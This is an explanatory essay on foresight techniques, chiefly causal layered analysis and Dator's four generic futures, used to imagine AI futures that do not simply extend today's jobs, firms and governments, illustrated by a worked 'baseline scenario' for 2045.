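# Foresight techniques for imagining AI futures that do not resemble the present

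## What a present-anchored image of the future is

Futures studies is a branch of social science that deals with possible, probable and preferred futures. It grew out of military, policy and business planning from the 1950s onwards, and its practitioners have since developed many techniques for describing the future. Researchers now apply many of these techniques to artificial intelligence (AI). *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten years of computing papers and found 59 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of them, 20 of which appeared in 2022 or later.

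Many of these techniques exist to counter people's habit of imagining far more capable machines while keeping today's jobs, firms, governments and daily routines. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, describes this habit more generally. His impression from years of running futures workshops in Hawaii, not based on a count, is that most people first imagine the future as a continuation of whatever is happening now. If terrorism dominates today's worries, they imagine a future filled with terrorism too. Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, found a related pattern in the most cited papers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Technology drove most of the futures in those papers, though a growing number of authors contested that. They also note that Mark Weiser's influential vision of computing in the 21st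 century mostly reproduced the ideals of the American middle class.

### Images, scenarios, forecasts and foresight

An image of the future is a person's or group's picture of what a later time will be like, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak wrote a two-volume history of the idea in 1955. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Polak, Fred*, he tried to show that positive images of the future preceded and guided the great transformations of Western society, from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy. Polak considered only images that a public shares, according to Futures Garden's *Pull of the Future*. Dator, in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, also counts private images and adds that one person often holds several conflicting images and acts on them.

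A scenario is a description of a possible future, made without claiming that it will happen. It has to be put into words, unlike an image of the future, which can stay vague and unspoken. The strategist Herman Kahn borrowed the term from Hollywood while he worked for the RAND Corporation, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions and found that they largely agreed. A scenario is set in the future, concerns forces outside its users' control, takes the form of a story or description, should be possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Some writers apply the word to any alternative future, though Bishop and colleagues (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, point out that a narrower definition would reserve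 it for stories.

A forecast is a claim about the future that someone can later score, so it ideally includes a date and a probability. "AI systems might take over most office work" could be the start of a scenario, while "By the end of 2035 Germany will have fewer than half as many office workers as in 2025, with a probability of 20 per cent" is a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also separates the two, stating in a 2014 glossary entry, reproduced on the openmod wiki, that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Other writers use the terms more loosely. Barnett and colleagues cite a scheme that includes "predictive" scenarios about what will happen, explorative ones about what can happen, and normative ones about how to reach a target. Dator writes that futurists should "forecast" alternative futures, by which he means identify and examine them.

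Foresight is the wider activity of using scenarios and forecasts. *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (Asian Productivity Organization, 2021) defines strategic foresight as an organisation's capacity to think systematically about the future to inform decisions today. A ministry can do this without forecasts, for instance by writing three scenarios and looking for a law that works tolerably in each.

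Plausibility is how believable a scenario seems to a reader, which can differ from how probable it is. Every reader may find a well-told story about a run on a particular bank believable, even if it has one chance in a thousand of coming true this year. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a scenario as plausible enough when the evidence suffices to consider it "occurrable". Ordinary readers seem to use a rougher test. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) gathers research in which people judge plausibility by past events and what they already know. Specialists have no agreed meaning for the term, as *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) observes, and they dispute whether plausibility should decide which scenarios are kept.

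This reliance on past experience links plausibility to familiarity bias, the tendency to imagine futures that resemble what one already knows and to find them believable. Plausibility is one reader's judgment of one scenario, while familiarity bias is a tendency across many such judgments and in the scenarios people imagine.

### The baseline scenario

An image of the future is present-anchored when it keeps features of today's world without a reason why they should last. An invented example, the baseline scenario, shows how many such features fit into two sentences:

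> In 2045, AI systems do most office work. People work three days a week for firms, earn wages, pay taxes to national governments and consult AI doctors.

The scenario contains one large change, in who does the office work, and a shorter working week that presumably follows from it. Nearly everything else is unchanged from the 2020s.

- Wages: people still live by selling their time. If AI systems do most office work, the writer owes an account of what an employer gains from a human being on those three days, and of why income does not come from shares, rents or public payments instead.
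- Firms: the same kind of organisation still hires, manages and sells. One common explanation of firms is that employing people costs less than bargaining over every task. AI agents that bargain for almost nothing could make firms much smaller, and agents that a manager can copy at will could make them much larger.
- States: national governments still collect the taxes, apparently from earnings. A government that drew its revenue from data centres might have weaker reasons to attend to its citizens.
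- Human patients: the sick have roughly today's bodies, fall ill and then go to see a doctor, and the AI system sits in the doctor's chair. Constant monitoring could do away with the consultation. Nor do AI systems appear anywhere in the scenario except as staff.
- Human-paced change: 2045 looks settled, as if people had had time to rearrange the working week and one description could cover the whole year. If AI systems also speed up research, a description that fits January may be out of date by December.

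Any of these features may turn out to be right, so present-anchoring depends on whether the writer has a reason for keeping them. One writer might keep national governments because they control territory, police and courts, and cheap office work takes none of these away. This reason explains why governments would survive the change, and a critic can challenge it, for example by asking what happens once the police depend on AI systems from abroad. Another writer might keep national governments because she thought of no alternative. Both could write the same sentence, so a researcher who only counts familiar features in finished texts will overstate present-anchoring.

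Psychologists have some evidence on where the unconsidered features of an imagined future come from. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) reports four experiments on whether people picture future events as more typical of their kind than past ones. In the first, 56 students described three encounters with homeless people, set either in the past year or in the coming one, and rated them on seven-point scales. Future encounters were more alike (4.38 against 3.64) and closer to the "average homeless person" (4.65 against 3.97). In the second, 73 online respondents described ordering pizza. Future orders were more alike (6.58 against 5.43 on a nine-point scale), but the difference in typicality (7.38 against 6.71) was not statistically significant. In the third, 76 students chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of 25 everyday actions. Making a list, for example,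 could be "writing things down" or "getting organized". They chose the abstract description for 73 per cent of future actions and 62 per cent of past ones. In the last, 38 students sketched a tropical holiday, either a year ago or a year ahead, and 21 judges who did not know that the sketches differed in time compared them in pairs. They chose the future sketch as the more prototypical in 59 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The printed test statistic for that result, 25.33, is consistent with comparing 59 per cent with zero; a comparison with 50 per cent gives about 3.8, which is still statistically significant. All these events are small and familiar, and no participant had to picture a changed society, so applying the findings to AI is an inference. But if people fall back on the typical case for a pizza order, when they have real memories to draw on, they probably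 also do so for an economy that nobody has seen.

### Content, confidence and accuracy

A foresight technique might change a scenario's content, people's confidence in it, or its accuracy, meaning how well it matches what happens. Suppose a team spends a day working on the baseline scenario. By evening, the scenario has no wages and every citizen lives on dividends from a public fund, so its content has changed. Team members who gave the original scenario a 60 per cent chance in the morning now give it 30, so their confidence has changed too. The team can't yet know whether the new scenario is more accurate, because that depends on what 2045 is like.

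Researchers need different measurements for content, confidence and accuracy. To assess content, independent readers can compare texts written before and after the exercise. To measure confidence, experimenters ask participants for probabilities or for a high and a low estimate. In the earlier debiasing experiments that Derbyshire and colleagues describe, researchers took a wider range as evidence of greater perceived uncertainty. A wider range will include the outcome more often, but it gives a planner less information. To measure accuracy, researchers need an outcome and a rule for scoring the forecast against it.

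The best-known rule for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which goes back to a US Weather Bureau paper, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 per cent probability that at least half of Germany's full-time employees will work four days a week or fewer by the end of 2030. The score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if that does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 whatever happens. Events with a 20 per cent chance occur one time in five, so the score is informative only over many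 forecasts.

Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a range of 0 to 2. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.42. He also showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another scores best by always forecasting the base rate, which is how often the event usually occurs.

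The baseline scenario cannot be given a Brier score as written, because it has a date but no probability and does not define "most office work". Someone could split it into separate forecasts about wages, tax revenue and medical consultations, which would show how quickly the whole scenario becomes less likely with each added detail. If five independent features each have an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent.

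### Strange scenarios and familiar ones

Making a scenario stranger than the baseline does not necessarily make it more useful. Dator half-jokingly proposes a law that useful ideas about the future should appear ridiculous, because new technologies permit new behaviour and values, which strike people as absurd or obscene until they become normal. But he concedes that some of futurists' ideas may deserve the ridicule, and he expects futurists to support the initially ridiculous ones with evidence. Even if every useful idea looks ridiculous at first, most ridiculous-looking ideas could still be useless, since a scenario can be strange in far more ways than it can be right. A scenario in which people have given up money by 2045 is no use to a planner if it doesn't explain how they trade. A scenario can also be strange only on the surface. A story about settlers on Mars who commute, draw salaries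 and book appointments with an AI doctor changes the location but otherwise keeps the baseline scenario.

Images of the future that resemble the present are also quite often correct. Dator grants that for millennia continuation was a reasonable prediction in many situations, though often wrong, but he thinks rapid change has made it dangerous. Brier's result about base rates supports predicting continuation over short periods, because a forecaster without special insight should predict what usually happens, and most institutions usually last from one year to the next. The base rate is much harder to find over twenty years, with a technology that may change who does the work, because it depends on which past changes count as similar. A forecaster who compares AI with the invention of farming has less reason to expect firms and wages to survive it than one who compares it with the spreadsheet.

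The main techniques against present-anchoring differ in the assumption they challenge. In causal layered analysis, a group examines the worldviews and metaphors behind the headlines, and so questions whether today's description of a problem is the right one. Dator's four generic futures (continuation, collapse, discipline and transformation) include worlds in which growth does not simply go on. With a futures wheel, participants trace the consequences of a change and then the consequences of those, which counters the assumption that effects stop after the first round. Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works back to the present, which removes the assumption that current trends determine the outcome. In a premortem, people suppose that their plan has failed and explain why. This uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened, and it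 weakens the belief that events will take the expected course. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson applies standard social science to a society of emulated human minds, without assuming that present institutions carry over unchanged. With wild cards and deliberately implausible scenarios, people explore futures without first requiring them to look believable.

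## Causal layered analysis

Causal layered analysis (CLA) uncovers the assumptions beneath a picture of the future and builds other futures from different assumptions. Sohail Inayatullah, who studied at the University of Hawaii, where Dator led the futures programme, developed the method and first presented it with a colleague in 1993. *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) divides an issue into four layers, from the surface down. The first is the litany, which consists of headlines and figures. The second is the social causes that experts give for what the litany reports. The third is the worldview that makes those causes seem the relevant ones, and the fourth is the myth or metaphor that gives the worldview its emotional force.

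### How a description limits the futures people see

Inayatullah's premise is that the way people describe an issue determines which futures they can see. He takes it from poststructuralism, a school of thought he associates with Michel Foucault. Poststructuralists ask how a society came to treat its categories as natural, and who gains from them. In Inayatullah's example, a researcher who forecasts population has already decided that the number of people matters more than how much each of them consumes, and her scenarios will differ mainly in their birth rates. Similarly, a ministry that asks how many jobs AI will destroy has chosen to count jobs, and will tend to overlook futures in which people get their income some other way.

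This is also why Inayatullah does not aim at prediction. Forecasters have to fix their categories before anyone can score the forecast, and he wants to "undefine" the future by questioning those categories. He uses alternative futures to make the present look strange, so that people stop taking it for granted. He concludes that CLA does not forecast, "but perhaps, neither should futures studies". His list of eight benefits starts with a wider and richer range of scenarios and does not include accuracy.

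In its modest form, the premise is that descriptions steer attention, so a new description brings new options to mind. A workshop needs only this version. Inayatullah goes further and holds that language constitutes reality, meaning that it helps to make things what they are. This is plausible for money or citizenship, which exist because people treat them as existing, but much less plausible for a data centre's electricity supply, which can fail however people describe it.

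### The four layers and their evidence

*Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 2009), a later handbook chapter, gives facilitators rough rules for sorting what participants say. These rules, together with the chapter's notes on where each kind of statement usually appears, indicate what counts as evidence at each layer.

- Litany: the public description of an issue, in which trends, problems and events appear unconnected and often exaggerated. Statements that people can easily check go here, such as a warning of local water shortages within three years. The evidence is statistics and news reports.
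- Social causes: economic, political, cultural and historical factors, along with proposals about what governments, companies or citizens should do. The evidence is data and theory linking one factor to another, of the kind that policy institutes publish. Analysts may dispute the data, but they leave the framing of the issue alone.
- Worldview: assumptions that stay the same whoever is speaking. Inayatullah puts large claims here that are hard to verify, such as a call for a "Left-Green" water system in place of a market. Analysts can look for evidence in the history of a term, in what opposing parties both take for granted, and in how another civilisation would pose the problem.
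- Myth or metaphor: stories and images that work on the emotions, such as water as God's gift to man. The evidence is folk sayings, marketing slogans, works of art and the participants' own figures of speech.

Participants in the Bangkok course applied causal layered analysis to the city's traffic. At the litany layer, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the remedy was to hire transport consultants. At the social-causes layer, the problem was too few roads, and the remedy was to build more, with mobile phones to pass the time until they were built. At the worldview layer, participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and the belief that cities are better than villages, and proposed decentralising the economy so that people would not have to leave home. At the metaphor layer, they wanted new metaphors about what it means to be Thai, including self-reliance and farming.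 Only the last two layers led to a future in which fewer people need to drive into Bangkok.

A group normally starts after collecting a good deal of material on its topic. At each layer, it asks what the problem is, what would solve it, who could do so and where people get their information. As the group moves down the layers, responsibility shifts from governments and companies towards voluntary associations, leaders and artists, and the solutions take longer. At the worldview layer, the group also describes the issue as a Green, a feminist or a techno-utopian would. At the bottom layer, it chooses a different metaphor and works back up, asking which worldview would fit the metaphor, which institutions would fit the worldview and which headlines would follow. Inayatullah insists on this return because otherwise the group improves its categories without making its policies wiser.

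Causal layered analysis is easier with some groups than with others. Education staff at Southern Cross University in Australia, who were worried about falling enrolments, contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge, and used the garden to imagine futures they wanted. Inayatullah's hardest and "least satisfying" case was with senior managers at the same university, who discussed a cut in government funding. They found it nearly impossible to think outside administrative and capitalist terms, because their jobs depended on those terms. They still produced four scenarios, one of which was the collapse of the Australian university system. A similar difficulty probably applies to imagining AI futures, where people who live on wages from a firm may find wages and firms the hardest features to question.

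### The baseline scenario, taken apart and rebuilt

*Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 2005) describes a case close to the baseline scenario, on the future of managers. The litany question was how many managers the world would need in 2010. At deeper layers, people could ask which skills managers would need, then whether networks would make managers unnecessary, and finally why societies put command and control at their centre.

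In the baseline scenario, the litany is that AI systems do most office work and people work three days a week. A group could use figures on hours worked and tasks automated to support or dispute this, and would probably argue about whether the number should be three days or four. At the social-causes layer, the group would look for causes of the short week, such as AI systems that cost less than clerks, unions that bargain for time off, or a government that spreads the remaining work to protect its income tax. Typical remedies would be retraining and a tax on AI systems.

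At the worldview layer, the group would notice that an employers' federation and a trade union both assume, in that argument, that people get income and standing from a job, that firms organise production, and that governments are funded by taxes on earnings. The metaphor beneath these assumptions is AI as a tool or an employee. In this metaphor, each AI system takes over a position that a person has left, and the positions themselves do not change.

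Suppose the group replaces this metaphor with AI as a language. Nobody hires a language. People grow up in one, share it with others and change it by using it. In a worldview that fits, what a person can do depends on the community whose AI system she shares, so belonging matters as much as having a job does now. For the social causes, the group then needs institutions. A shared system could match what members need with what others offer, which would leave firms with much less to organise and few reasons to keep a payroll. Governments would find few wages to tax and might charge for land and energy instead. Because members use the system all day, it would detect most illnesses before they thought of seeing a doctor. Back at the litany, the scenario might read:

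> In 2045, people belong to communities that each share an AI system, as they might share a language. Few people have employers, and governments fund themselves through charges for land and energy. This week, two large communities discovered that they can no longer understand each other's agreements.

The new metaphor has changed wages, firms, taxes and medicine, and critics can attack the reason given for each change. The scenario is weakest on ownership. A language costs almost nothing to run, but an AI system needs chips and electricity, and whoever owns these could cut a community off. The language metaphor hides this problem, and the group would discover it only by returning to the social causes and asking who pays. The exercise also gives no reason to think the rebuilt scenario is more probable than the baseline.

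### Three applications to AI

Published applications to AI have gone further in diagnosing present ideas than in describing different societies. In *To Augment Human Capacity*, Farrow (2019) applied CLA and Foucault's approach to history, which focuses on breaks between ways of thinking, to 5,000 years of AI's development. The deepest element she found is a human drive to expand mental and physical capacity, gain advantage, survive and flourish. At the worldview layer, she argues that ageing populations, war, displacement, protectionism and worries about ecology and energy have shifted the outlooks on which AI rests. Social responses to AI, research priorities and headlines have also shifted. These shifts are specific enough to debate. However, an AI that augments human capacity is still close to a tool, and the proposed drive is general enough to fit the baseline scenario, a ban on AI or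 almost anything in between.

Farrow later combined the method with other futures methods in two workshops on how organisations might adapt to AI, reported in *Organisational Artificial Intelligence Future Scenarios* (2020). The 15 participants were volunteers, not all of them attended both workshops, and they contributed more than 180 separate items. Farrow acknowledges that this is not a detailed empirical study. *Extending the Participant's Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology*, from another of her projects, analyses user stories (short statements of what someone wants from a system) and derives guiding principles for teams that deploy AI. Such principles may well be useful to an organisation, but a project on how organisations should adapt to AI assumes that organisations will still exist.

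Dufva and Slotte Dufva (2020), in *The itching back of a cyborg*, worked through all four layers and back. They began with the litany that AI is "the new electricity", a phrase that Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng popularized. At the social-causes layer they found a simple chain of reasoning in which technical progress brings new applications, these make industries more competitive, and everyone benefits. They called the worldview "capitalism on steroids" and described it as Western and white. Their main evidence included a European Commission report warning that resisting AI would only make adaptation more expensive. They placed the myth of a cure for everything at the bottom, together with its opposite, technology as a poison, since the Greek word *pharmakon* means both.

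They then rebuilt the layers from two other myths. In the myth of the eternal cyborg, people merge with machines to extend their abilities and their lives. Its worldview centres on humans, in practice wealthy white Western men. At the social-causes layer, people "update" themselves with implants, and the litany is AI as a way to the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI surpasses everything else. In the ecosystem myth, AI is one more being among species that depend on each other, as people depend on their gut bacteria. Its worldview no longer centres on humans, AI develops together with planetary, social and political systems, and the litany becomes "AI as one piece of the puzzle".

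The cyborg future changes one important feature of the baseline scenario, the human patient with today's body. Dufva and Slotte Dufva concede that it keeps the original belief in progress and human supremacy. The ecosystem future sounds more radical, but it does not describe who owns AI systems, who works or how people get food. Its most specific element is a hope that AI will bring neither doom nor riches for a few. It mostly states values and offers few consequences that a planner could use. However, Dufva and Slotte Dufva offered both futures to illustrate the process and did not claim they were the best alternatives. They also suspected that CLA tends to keep people at the level of analysis, and proposed adding hands-on experience, such as making pictures with an AI app and discussing how it felt.

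Inayatullah has also applied the method to AI himself. *Love, Power, and Spirit* (Milojević and Inayatullah, 2026) presents two versions of every layer, one for the present and one for a transformed world.

| Layer | Present | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Algorithmic violence, data extraction, insecure work | AI tutors, learning everywhere, a global democratic process |
| Social causes | Late capitalism under Western, male-dominated structures | A digital commons, community economics, global rules for equity |
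| Worldview | Technology as progress, AI as a neutral tool | An ecological outlook that respects spiritual and intuitive knowledge |
| Myth or metaphor | "Surveillance monster", "bureaucratic assistant" | "Partner in evolution", a "Mycelium Network" like the fungal threads between trees |

"Algorithmic violence" here means harm that software does by leaving people out, such as when a drop-down menu has no entry for someone born in Yugoslavia. Workshop participants supplied several of the metaphors, and a group in Thailand imagined a personal AI Buddha that would give moral guidance.

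The paper also contains four scenarios, running from no change to radical change. In the no-change scenario, jobs as we know them disappear and gig platforms manage a growing class of insecure workers. In the second, governments regulate reluctantly and provide a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but unevenly. In the third, "adaptive" scenario, cooperative AI platforms spread wealth, and there may be a world democracy with one vote per person. These scenarios change wages and states, although the adaptive one keeps students, universities and elections. In the radical scenario, humans, AI and spirit evolve together, and institutions are mostly absent.

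Milojević and Inayatullah call that last scenario their preferred future, so they are open about the influence of their values. It also resembles ideas they already held. The Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, whose layered account of the mind helped to inspire CLA, argued long ago that the next stage of human evolution would be spiritual. Milojević and Inayatullah set out the four layers in their conclusion, after the scenarios, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysis produced the scenarios or organised them afterwards. Inayatullah wants people to create futures they desire, and the paper succeeds by that standard, but a planner who wants to be surprised would learn more from a radical future that its authors had not been hoping for.

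### Whether deeper layers cause surface events

The word "causal" in the method's name suggests that myths produce worldviews, worldviews produce institutions, and institutions produce headlines. Inayatullah's cases support a weaker claim. In Bangkok, participants traced the traffic to an outlook that had come down through colonialism, yet Thailand never became a European colony. The outlook may have arrived through imitation or trade, but showing this would take evidence, such as a comparison of cities whose planners held different views. Events also change worldviews. In Farrow's account, war and energy worries changed the worldviews beneath AI, and Inayatullah himself recalls Marshall McLuhan's idea that people create technology, which then creates them. If events and worldviews shape each other, changing a metaphor is one of several ways to change the future, and it may have little effect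 against the owners of the data centres.

*Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science* (2020), a post on a University of Turku blog, raises the question of whether explanations at the social-causes layer are evidence for a worldview, or whether people need the worldview before they can give such explanations. In the second case, the analysis would be circular, since the worldview would have shaped the evidence for it.

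In *Understanding Futures of Science*, Virmajoki (2022), who is also from Turku and sympathetic to CLA, thinks that a worldview provides the framework for causal explanations but that findings can still count for or against it. His example is Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Thomas Kuhn used it to support his view that science changes through revolutions between incompatible ways of seeing the world. A study Virmajoki cites found that after eminent life scientists died, researchers who had never worked with them published more in the same subfield, and that many of these researchers came from outside it. Virmajoki takes this as support for Kuhn. If no outsiders had moved in, Kuhn's view would have lost some support, so a claim about a worldview is testable when the analyst can say what ought to follow from it.

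Myths may be testable in the same way. Inayatullah describes them as unconscious, which would make them hard to check. But *Duck, You Sucker!* points to an exception in the logical empiricists, 20th-century philosophers who believed that a statement's meaning depends on how one could confirm it. They often wrote this belief down but never fully defined it. An analyst of AI policy can likewise look for a metaphor in what officials openly write, and critics can check the same documents.

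It is less certain that two analysts would find the same metaphor. In one analysis of one litany, Dufva and Slotte Dufva mention a cure, a poison, a parasite and a narcotic. Virmajoki finds a different conviction behind each of three philosophies of science, all concerned with the same history, and observes that philosophers can choose the episodes that suit them. Inayatullah does not think that precision matters much here, and writes that debating which idea belongs at which layer "defeats the purpose of the layers". That is reasonable for a brainstorming technique, whose users benefit from having many metaphors, but it means that nobody can claim to have found the one myth beneath a policy. A simple test would be for several analysts to read the same fifty speeches about AI separately and then compare their metaphors. Neither Dufva and Slotte Dufva nor Milojević and Inayatullah report such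 a test.

Results that count against an analysis are even rarer. Dufva and Slotte Dufva criticised the Commission report on the grounds that its author could think only in terms of growth. The report also discussed universal basic income, which might seem to weaken this criticism, but they took the discussion as further support because it still assumed growth. They may be right, but they did not say what the report could have contained to change their minds.

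The futurist Peter Bishop has objected that users of CLA treat deeper values as better than the litany. Inayatullah replies that even an ideal society would develop its own litany, and that staying with myths while neglecting the other layers is "a recipe for disaster". He adds that people who benefit from the present system will find the method uncomfortable because it reveals their interests. No doubt this often happens, but a participant may also reject a metaphor because it is wrong, and a facilitator who attributes every protest to exposed interests will miss the error.

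Anyone imagining the future can also get only so far from the present. Virmajoki reports the philosopher Luca Tambolo's argument that historians who imagine alternative histories of science rely on present science to know how the world works, which pulls their stories back towards what actually happened. The same limit applies to metaphors for AI. Cyborgs, ecosystems, fungal networks and the language of the rebuilt baseline scenario were all familiar before anyone applied them to 2045. CLA can therefore change a scenario's content a great deal while drawing on equally familiar images. Virmajoki responds that the present may look inevitable only because people lack the tools to imagine alternatives.

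Inayatullah bases his list of the method's weaknesses on running workshops, and there has been no controlled test of the method on AI scenarios. He warns that participants can spend so long questioning assumptions that they never design a policy, or can speculate about layers of meaning and forget the people who hold the views being discussed. The fixed categories may limit newcomers' imagination. People who insist that every statement is either true or false find the method hard, and so do relativists, who reject the claim that some meanings lie deeper than others. He weighs these weaknesses against the method's ability to bring together people who reason from data, from institutions and from stories, and to give each of them a place in the discussion. He recommends combining it with other methods, including backcasting to produce a plan of action. Unlike Dator's four generic futures, the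 layers do not prescribe any outcomes to consider, so a group that prefers not to think about collapse can work through all four layers without imagining it.

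## Dator's four generic futures

A group using Dator's four generic futures has to consider continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation, even if it would rather not think about collapse. Dator derived these classes from a collection of images of the future. He at first expected good data and models to reveal the one true future, but gave this up because he kept finding forecasts that contradicted each other yet made sense to anyone who accepted their premises.

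Dator looked for images of the future in government and corporate plans, politicians' statements, laws, opinion polls, science fiction and the closing paragraphs where authors speculate. He also listened to students and audiences around the world. He found that most of the images fell naturally into one of four groups. He left out "flat" images from societies that expected almost no change, and the belief that whatever will be, will be. He calls the groups generic because the images in each share theories, methods and data, though their details vary endlessly.

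### The four classes

- Continued growth: the economy keeps growing, and governments, schools and other institutions exist to keep it growing. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments and by far the most common image. Where an economy is stagnating or shrinking, he speaks of "renewed" growth.
- Collapse: society falls, from whatever cause, either to extinction or to a "lower" stage of development than today's. The cause may be economic, environmental or moral, or may come from outside, like an invasion or a meteor. A single town or company can collapse while the rest of the world carries on.
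- Discipline: people organise life around fundamental values and put survival and fair distribution ahead of growth. Some think that growth destroys places and customs they love. Others would welcome growth but believe that a finite planet will put an end to it. The values might be Christian charity, love of the land or the North Korean doctrine of Juche.
- Transformation: technology changes all life, including human beings, into a "posthuman" form, and intelligent life spreads from an artificial Earth into the solar system. Robotics and AI come first in Dator's list of the technologies responsible, which also includes genetic engineering and space settlement.

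Dator insists that none of the four futures is the best or worst case. He argues that collapse appeals to people who want a simpler life, and that every disaster has winners as well as losers. Doctors, lawyers and the police, for example, earn their living from other people's disasters. For most of his career, clients refused to consider collapse and many futurists left it out to please them, until the economic crisis of 2008 almost made it a new official view. His claim that every disaster has winners works for a society that declines, but his definition of collapse also covers human extinction, which leaves none. This gap is serious for AI foresight because extinction is one of the outcomes that worry AI researchers.

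Dator also claims that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. He gives no argument for this, and the probabilities depend on how the futures are classified. If collapse were split into extinction and decline, the same reasoning would give each of the five futures a probability of 20 per cent instead of 25. The claim makes more sense as a rule for dividing a group's attention, and Dator does ask people to consider all four "in equal measure and sincerity".

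### Spending time inside a future

The four futures exercise is the fourth part of a seven-part process. Participants first discuss their community's past, its present problems, and the trends and new issues ahead. After the exercise they describe a future they prefer, decide what to do about it now, and set up a permanent group to keep looking ahead. The whole process can take half a day or several months. The School of International Futures (SOIF) lists Myanmar, tourism, families and logistics among the subjects to which Dator and his colleagues have applied it.

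Organisers divide at least 12 people among four rooms, in groups of no more than ten. They furnish each room as one of the futures, with objects, sounds and actors, or hand out a written description if they can't. Participants know only the future assigned to their room. Organisers instruct them to accept it as they accept the time and place of their birth: "Love it, because you can't leave it." Participants are not allowed to argue about whether it will happen. They discuss what most people do all day, which of today's problems have gone and which new ones have appeared.

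Each group judges how probable and desirable its future is only at this stage. It names five things to do now to bring about the good aspects of that future and five to prevent the bad ones. Dator prefers not to use facilitators, who tend to take over. At the end, the organiser reads out all the descriptions, one member of each group reports back, and the organiser points out how many groups found a way to live successfully in their future.

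The Manoa school ran an elaborate version in August 2006 to open a project on Hawaii in 2050. More than 500 residents went to a convention centre without preparation and entered one of four furnished rooms, where "representatives from the future" led them through activities for 45 minutes. They then spent 45 minutes in a different future, and scribes recorded their answers to questions afterwards.

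Participants who have to say how they would spend a Tuesday in a strange scenario cannot dismiss it as easily as a reader can. They must fill in details they would otherwise leave as they are today, so the exercise could plausibly change what they imagine. The organiser's closing point is weaker because the instructions told every group to respond positively. The organisers also cannot tell whether the exercise changed anyone's confidence, because participants estimate the probability of their future only after discussing it. Asking for the same estimate beforehand as well would take a few minutes and allow a comparison.

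### Comparison with a two-by-two matrix

Many planners build their scenarios from a two-by-two matrix instead. A group lists what it is unsure about, picks the two uncertainties that matter most, and draws each as an axis between two extremes. It then writes a story for each of the four combinations. For the baseline scenario, one axis could run from gradual to fast progress in AI and the other from a single dominant AI company to many competing ones.

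Governments also use larger versions. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five narratives by combining six critical uncertainties in different ways. The uncertainties include AI capability, safety and geopolitics, and each has an axis with two extremes, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

A group using a matrix builds its futures from its own doubts, so if nobody doubts that people will earn wages in 2045, all four stories will include wages. Dator instead draws his futures from images that other people hold. He distinguishes them from high, medium and low settings of the same variables because they rest on different ideas of how the world works and often of what people ought to do. With his method, even a finance ministry that has never questioned growth has to spend an hour imagining a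 society that has given it up.

Unlike Dator's fixed classes, the matrix lets users choose the uncertainties that matter most to them. A health ministry, for example, can choose the two that would most affect its budget. Its four stories will then cover every combination of the extremes it chose, whereas no logical rule guarantees that Dator's classes cover every possibility.

### The baseline scenario in four societies

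The four classes can show how much of an AI scenario depends on society. In each of these versions of the baseline scenario, AI systems can do most office work and most of a family doctor's work, and nothing more advanced. Continued growth might look like this:

> In 2045, AI systems do most office work, and the economy is four times as large as in 2025. People still work five days a week for firms, because customers pay extra for a human host, coach or nurse, and there is always something new to buy. Taxes on these wages pay for AI doctors, and voters dismiss any government that lets growth slow.

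In a collapse, the same AI systems have much less to administer:

> In 2045, AI systems do most of the office work that is left. When wages fell in the 2030s, governments that depended on income tax could no longer pay for police, pensions or debts. Most people now live in small towns that grow their own food and guard their own power station. The town's AI system keeps the accounts and examines sick people, though it often recommends drugs that nobody makes any more.

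A disciplined society decides what the saved labour is for:

> In 2045, AI systems do most office work, and nobody gets richer from it. Every household receives the same ration of energy and goods. People spend three days a week looking after children, old people and the land as an unpaid duty. AI doctors treat everyone up to the same limit, and most people think it shameful to ask for more.

In a transformation, the people have changed:

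> In 2045, AI systems do most office work, for clients whom an office worker of 2025 would struggle to understand. Many people have linked their brains and share memories, so a firm can't tell where one employee ends and the next begins. Others live on the seabed in redesigned bodies and consult AI doctors about their new senses. National governments survive mainly as social clubs for people who remember them.

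Wages survive in the first version and perhaps, in some form, in the last. The outcome depends on whether governments find a replacement for income tax in time, whether people agree on how much is enough, and whether biologists and engineers alter the human body. Each version also has a weak point. For example, it is unclear who would stop households in the disciplined society from selling their rations, and the transformation needs advances in brain technology that AI clerks and doctors may do little to bring about.

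Dator, by contrast, varies the role of AI between scenarios. He wrote five futures for students at the International Space University in Strasbourg, including two versions of continued growth. In the transformation scenario, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work. The other four scenarios do not mention AI, so a student assigned to collapse never has to ask what AI would do there. Using the classes this way suggests that advanced AI and transformation always go together, but whether they do is one of the questions a study of AI futures should answer.

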